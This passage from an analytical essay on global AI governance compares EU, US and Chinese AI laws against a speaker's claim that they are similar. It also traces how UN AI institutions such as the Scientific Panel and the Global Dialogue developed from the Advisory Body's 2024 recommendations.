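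Meanwhile the rivalry went on. In September Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The two governments are guarding their sources of power while discussing accidents that could hurt them both, which fits Daws's first reason better than his phrase "trust building". Such talks don't require much trust, but the governments do have to agree on what an accident is. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) lists a further meeting in Miami, where the G20 leaders gather in mid-December.

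### What he said in China in 2026

Daws's remarks in 2026 are more hopeful than his talk, and they focus on Asia. At the Boao Forum on 25 March, he named data use, safety and job losses among the areas that need safeguards, according to Dawn. His ten risks had left out employment. He praised Singapore's new governance framework for AI agents as useful preparation for "a million 'lobsters' beginning to interact in the world". The lobsters were copies of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had become very popular in China.

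In its voluntary framework, Singapore asks organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do and reach, make particular people accountable for it, add technical controls, and tell users what they are responsible for. These are sensible rules for an organisation that runs its own agent. They help less with Daws's million lobsters, where the agents belong to different people and may cause trouble only when they interact.

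In *Asia turns a new leaf in its AI ascent*, a China Daily report on the forum, Li (2026) quotes him as saying that EU, US and Chinese legislation shows "a high degree of similarity" in system testing, safe deployment and performance monitoring. He added that ASEAN's safety network and UN-led mechanisms offered viable routes to global cooperation. According to the summary of his CGTN interview, he called Asia and China a "key breakthrough" for AI governance.

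At Renmin University, he discussed robots, digital sovereignty (roughly, developing countries' control over their own data and systems) and three-way cooperation on robotics standards. The headline of Pandaily's *'China Can Make Special Contributions in the Next Decade'* comes from him. An AI-generated summary on PulseAugur turned this into the stronger claim that China "can lead" in AI and robotics standards. The short descriptions do not name the three parties or explain how developing countries would gain sovereignty if they bought their robots from China.

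China Daily, CGTN, Xinhua and Global Times are Chinese state or Communist Party media. They have an interest in presenting China's rules as mainstream, and a quotation of one or two sentences may omit any reservations Daws had. His claim about similar laws is still specific enough to check.

### How similar are the laws?

The table below shows the main rules as of December 2026. The American column uses California's rules because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law.

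| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The AI Act requires tests of high-risk systems and adversarial tests of the most powerful models | California requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks | Public generative AI services need a security assessment, which covers political content |
| Deployment | Makers of high-risk systems certify that they comply, usually by checking themselves | California requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model | Providers register many public services with the internet regulator before launch |
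| Monitoring | Providers track performance and report serious incidents | California requires reports of critical safety incidents | Providers remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities |

Daws is right about the outline, since all three places expect developers to look for problems before release and to keep watching for them afterwards. A lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI* also sees some core principles starting to emerge in new laws around the world, but he finds "very substantial inconsistencies" as well.

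Those inconsistencies begin with what each jurisdiction tests for. A chatbot that criticises the Chinese Communist Party may fail its assessment in China, where the national standard tests for content that violates "core socialist values", but the same answer is not a safety failure in the EU or California. A hiring tool that marks down women is high-risk under the EU's Act. California's frontier law does not cover it, because that law deals with disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage, though other Californian rules apply discrimination law to hiring software. The overlap is greatest for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The EU and California both expect the biggest developers to assess that danger, and China's national AI safety framework, which is not law, lists it as a risk.

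The governments also give different people the power to block an AI system. A Chinese regulator can keep a chatbot off the market by refusing to register it. California mostly requires companies to publish their own safety plans and fines those that don't follow them. The EU falls between these. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, but the EU moved this year to postpone most duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. Some of the European law Daws was comparing therefore did not yet apply.

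Comparative studies mostly stress the differences. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* traces them to lasting priorities: the EU puts rights first, and the United States puts private innovation first. It notes that a US federal policy framework of March 2026 opposed creating a new AI regulator. It also describes a contest between the federal government and California over whether state rules should survive, so the patchwork exists within the United States as well as between countries. Even the World Internet Conference, based in Beijing, found countries' legislative models "significantly differentiated".

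Daws's claim is more plausible if it is read as applying only to AI in physical machines such as robots. Li introduces the quotation as a remark about AI "in the real economy", and the Boao panel was about humanoid robots. A robot that crushes a worker's hand is unsafe in any country, so engineers can agree on a test without agreeing about politics. China's industry ministry issued its first set of standards for humanoid robots in February 2026. In July a forum in Shanghai began drafting worldwide guidelines for AI-driven industrial machines, including their functional safety, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026). Regulators might one day accept each other's safety tests for such machines, but they are much less likely to do so for a chatbot that answers questions about Taiwan.

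## New UN institutions for AI: his forecast and what was built

In the OxPeace talk, Daws traced the UN's claim to a role in AI to Guterres's speech at the Security Council's first meeting on the subject, in July 2023. Guterres pointed to the opening of the UN Charter, which promises "to save succeeding generations from the scourge of war". Daws calls this "almost a mandate" in the University of Oxford transcript. He reasoned that the UN can't serve future generations, or prevent future wars, if it ignores a technology that will change humanity's path.

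"Almost" is accurate, because the preamble states aims but grants no powers. Governments later narrowed the aim as well by limiting the two AI bodies they created to non-military AI, so neither can address the subject of the sentence Guterres quoted.

### Three models

Guterres formed the Advisory Body in October 2023 to propose how the world should govern AI. Daws thought it would probably recommend new institutions modelled on those in other fields, and named three that people had "talked about a lot". Guterres had listed the same three in his July 2023 speech, so Daws was reporting an existing debate as well as forecasting its outcome.

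The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries with nuclear power, medicine and agriculture, and in return they guarantee not to turn the technology into weapons. Inspectors check that they comply. If the agency's 35-state board finds that a country has broken its commitments, it can report the country to the Security Council. Daws mentioned both the help and the "monitoring and enforcement".

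The help would carry over to AI fairly easily, since poorer countries want computing power and training. Governments could also share reports of AI incidents, as they do for nuclear accidents through the IAEA. The bargain is harder to copy. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, points out that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and expects AI weapons to be neither. States also control much of the material that nuclear weapons need, whereas private companies own many of the best AI models, so governments can't simply offer other countries access to them. And the IAEA depends on the Security Council for enforcement, where the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves.

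Scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assess published research but don't carry out inspections. Governments comment on the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers by consensus, so they can't easily disown its wording later. Daws wanted something similar for AI, in which researchers and officials would track a fast-moving technology together.

Shared science is probably the easiest of these functions to transfer, but the IPCC's timetable would not work. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, notes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that each IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. An AI report that took that long would describe obsolete systems. Evidence is also harder to get, because much of what is known about the most advanced AI stays inside the companies that build it, whereas climate scientists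 can measure the atmosphere themselves.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards and leaves countries to apply them. Experts from government and industry develop the safety rules, national regulators enforce them on airlines and manufacturers, and auditors check the regulators. Countries have a strong reason to comply because other countries can turn away their aircraft if they don't. A plane from New York can therefore land in Geneva without a new safety audit.

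This approach fits Daws's wider outlook best because it combines common standards with national enforcement and needs no world regulator. In principle, any country could refuse to admit an AI model that had failed agreed tests. But many countries have no regulator able to run such tests, and the threat of refusal puts little pressure on a company unless the market is large. The EU can make an American company change its product, while a small island that rejects it may have to go without. Regulators can also distinguish civilian from military aircraft, but people might use the same AI model to plan a holiday or a cyberattack.

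Daws also said that the day after a standard appears, the model has changed so much that the standard is "no longer relevant". Using a borrowed comparison, he likened this difficulty to designing a car that is already moving.

That is a good argument against standards for how engineers should build a system, but a weaker one against standards for what the system must not do. A crash test doesn't depend on the type of engine, and a test of whether a model will help someone make nerve gas stays relevant however the model works, although testers will need to keep making it harder. People have also kept writing standards despite the speed of change. The Advisory Body counted three AI standards from the main international standards organisations in 2018 and 117 by June 2024. It complained that these organisations had no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency",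 which is a separate problem from speed.

The Advisory Body also discussed a model that Daws left out, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no founding treaty. Members review one another's rules, and countries that fall short suffer damage to their reputation. A similar body for AI may be more realistic than one modelled on the IAEA, because a few willing governments could start it. It would also repeat what Daws says China resents about the OECD, since most countries would be judged by rules they had no part in writing.

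### What the Advisory Body recommended

Daws expected the final report in July 2024, and it came out in September. It made seven recommendations:

1. An independent scientific panel that would publish a yearly report, with shorter research digests every quarter.
2. A policy dialogue between governments and others, twice a year, where states could also share serious AI incidents voluntarily.
3. A standards exchange to keep a register of definitions and standards and identify gaps.
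4. A network of centres to train officials and researchers and give them computing power and data.
5. A global fund to help countries that can't afford these things.
6. A framework for how developers obtain and use training data.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest.

Daws was right about the IPCC, which the Advisory Body cited as a precedent for its panel. The standards exchange only slightly resembled ICAO, since it would compare standards but not audit anyone. The network and the fund adopted the IAEA's assistance role but not its inspections.

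The Advisory Body considered an international AI agency and decided not to recommend one for now. It found that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It described developments that might change this assessment: the prospect of AI that people cannot control or contain, systems that investigators cannot trace to any person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence".

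The Advisory Body also warned that governments may respond too late if they wait for a threat to emerge. Yet an agency with inspectors would take years to negotiate and staff. The Body's answer was a "watching brief", in which experts would look for emerging threats and governments would decide when to act. That is sensible if the experts give several years' warning, but governments may have reasons not to recognise a threshold when they reach it.

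### What governments adopted

Daws had told his audience that the UN's Summit of the Future would agree a Global Digital Compact "with AI at its heart". Sweden and Zambia were leading the negotiations. Governments adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024. One of its five objectives concerns AI, and the others cover matters such as internet access and data. In the Compact, governments committed to two of the seven recommendations, the panel and the dialogue.

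They then took eleven months to agree how the two would work. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, passed without a vote on 26 August 2025. It created a Scientific Panel of 40 people who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or employer. Each year they must summarise existing research in a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that it cannot tell governments what to do.

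The resolution also created the Global Dialogue, an annual meeting of governments and others that lasts up to two days. Its co-chairs write a summary, and participants do not have to agree on an outcome. The Advisory Body had wanted two meetings a year and a place to share incidents, but the resolution provides for only one and does not mention incidents. The Assembly gave neither body new money, but told the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources and invited donations.

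The consensus had broken down by February 2026, when the Assembly had to vote to appoint the panel's members. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, regretted that a vote had been held.

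The panel first met on 3 March, with the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as co-chairs. By the summer it had a preliminary report. *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, published by the UN information office UNRIC, reports the panel's warning that AI might do catastrophic damage, either by itself or through human misuse. The co-chairs presented the report in Geneva in July at the first Global Dialogue, which GDN Online described as a place to discuss rules, not negotiate a treaty.

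Governments have built a version of one of Daws's three models, the IPCC. They have also begun work similar to the IAEA's development work. Guterres told the meeting that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for the training network by July, and he promised proposals for the fund (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The UN still has nobody to inspect AI developers and no aviation-style system for auditing how countries regulate them.

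The Dialogue's clearest achievement so far is attendance. In 2024 the Advisory Body found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none of the seven AI agreements and initiatives it examined outside the UN. At the Geneva meeting, 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to Guterres in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). His figure may be too high, since every UN member could take part in the Assembly's AI resolutions of 2024. Even so, Daws had asked for this sort of participation. Any influence those countries gain will depend on what the meetings decide, and so far the meetings are not meant to decide much.

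### The panel Oxford proposed

While governments were negotiating, three Oxford researchers published a different design. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) responded to a UN draft of March 2025 that had paired 20 experts with a 40-member advisory committee of individuals. The researchers wanted governments on the committee instead. They thank Daws and four others for feedback, but the acknowledgement doesn't show whether he agreed with them.

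| | Oxford proposal, April 2025 | Resolution, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | A council of 40 states approves the experts and the annual report | The General Assembly appoints the members and hears updates, but does not approve reports |
| Experts | 15 to 20 on a central committee, plus 15 to 20 in each of four working groups | 40 members, who create working groups as needed |
| Ties to industry | None on the central committee; up to three people in each working group | Members must disclose conflicts of interest |
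| Decisions | Two-thirds of the council can approve or amend the report | No voting rule |

The four working groups would have covered AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on economies and societies, access to it, and its use in development. Morse and colleagues argued that governments are more likely to use a report they helped approve. They chose a two-thirds vote because the IPCC's consensus rule would be too slow for an annual report. A government that lost the vote could record its dissent in a footnote.

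On a council of 40, changing the experts' text would take 27 states, so neither the United States nor China could weaken it alone. But approving the report would also take 27 votes, so 14 states could block it. Under the adopted design, no government can stop publication, but governments can more easily ignore a report they never voted for. The Oxford plan would also have needed 75 to 100 experts, which would have been hard to support from existing resources.

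For a panel that had to publish within months, the governments' choice looks better. With a council, governments would have had to win seats, approve experts and negotiate a text before a report came out. A seat on the council probably wouldn't have won over the United States, because the Trump administration objects to the UN's role in governing AI. The Oxford plan was stricter about industry, though. According to Oweke, four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. The Oxford rules would have kept them off the central committee.

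### Too slow, too ambitious, too political

The dates support those who call the UN slow. Guterres formed the Advisory Body in October 2023, and governments received the panel's first report 33 months later. Most of that time was spent getting governments to agree to a panel. The panel issued its first report about four months after its first meeting, which is very fast compared with the IPCC. Oweke warns that speed has a drawback, because long cycles allow many people to check the drafts, and the panel's short thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. A faster panel also doesn't make governments act faster on its findings.

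In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, answered such worries by saying that AI's effects were global but its governance was not, and that all 193 members would now have a seat at the table, Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances* reports.

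The American complaint is badly exaggerated as a description of what governments have built, since the panel can't recommend policies and the Dialogue can't bind anyone. There is more truth in a milder complaint, that the UN has an institutional interest in AI, though so far that interest seems to be more about securing budgets than controlling the industry. Oweke describes UN agencies competing for shrinking donations, fighting over mandates and lobbying governments to strengthen their own. Governments were wary enough of this to deny the UN's digital office sole charge of supporting the panel.

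Guterres also replied to people who see governance as the enemy of innovation, saying that the public trusts aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't show that the UN should be the regulator. National agencies decide which medicines patients can buy, and even in aviation the UN body relies on national regulators. His examples fit Daws's patchwork at least as well as they fit a global regime.

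The panel could become political through government influence or through disputes over its procedure. Developing countries wanted governments to have some guidance over its work and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence and largely won. But the resolution left out rules of procedure because governments couldn't agree on them, so the co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own. A government that dislikes a finding can therefore attack the procedure behind it. The best defence would be to publish the rules and explain clearly how the panel selects evidence.

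The American absence does the most damage. According to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), global regulation looks like "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete. The panel can publish without the US government's consent, but it can't make American companies show it their unreleased models. Rules for the most advanced systems also couldn't achieve much if the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, stayed outside them.

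Other governments have some leverage over companies that want to sell to them. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, President Macron of France proposed making access to markets depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said countries should buy an AI model only if they can cut it off in an emergency. These proposals are closer to the aviation model than anything the UN has adopted, and countries could adopt them without an American vote. They would work best if many countries set the same condition together.

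### A framework within a year

At the Barbados summit on 23 November, Guterres asked governments for much more than they had given him. He called on them to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, "within the next year". Speaking to reporters at the close, he asked governments only to "begin discussions". They could satisfy the second request with a meeting, but the first would require them to negotiate, in twelve months, something far more demanding than a resolution that had taken eleven months.

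His framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't do these things alone. The next day he told the Security Council that governments also needed common ways to verify risks, and that the companies had to be accountable too, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was in effect asking for the parts of Daws's forecast that governments had left out, which were common standards like ICAO's and some checking like the IAEA's. He did not say who would do the checking or what would happen to a company that refused. The American fear of a more powerful UN has more basis with this framework than with the panel.

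Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and when he spoke governments had not yet chosen his successor. Daws's earlier warning about the long work of persuasion after a UN report therefore applies here, because Guterres will not be in office to do that work for his proposal. There is an opening in 2027, when the Dialogue moves to New York and its co-chairs must try to get governments to agree on priorities for governing AI. Those priorities will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins that September, where governments can also decide whether the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue should continue.
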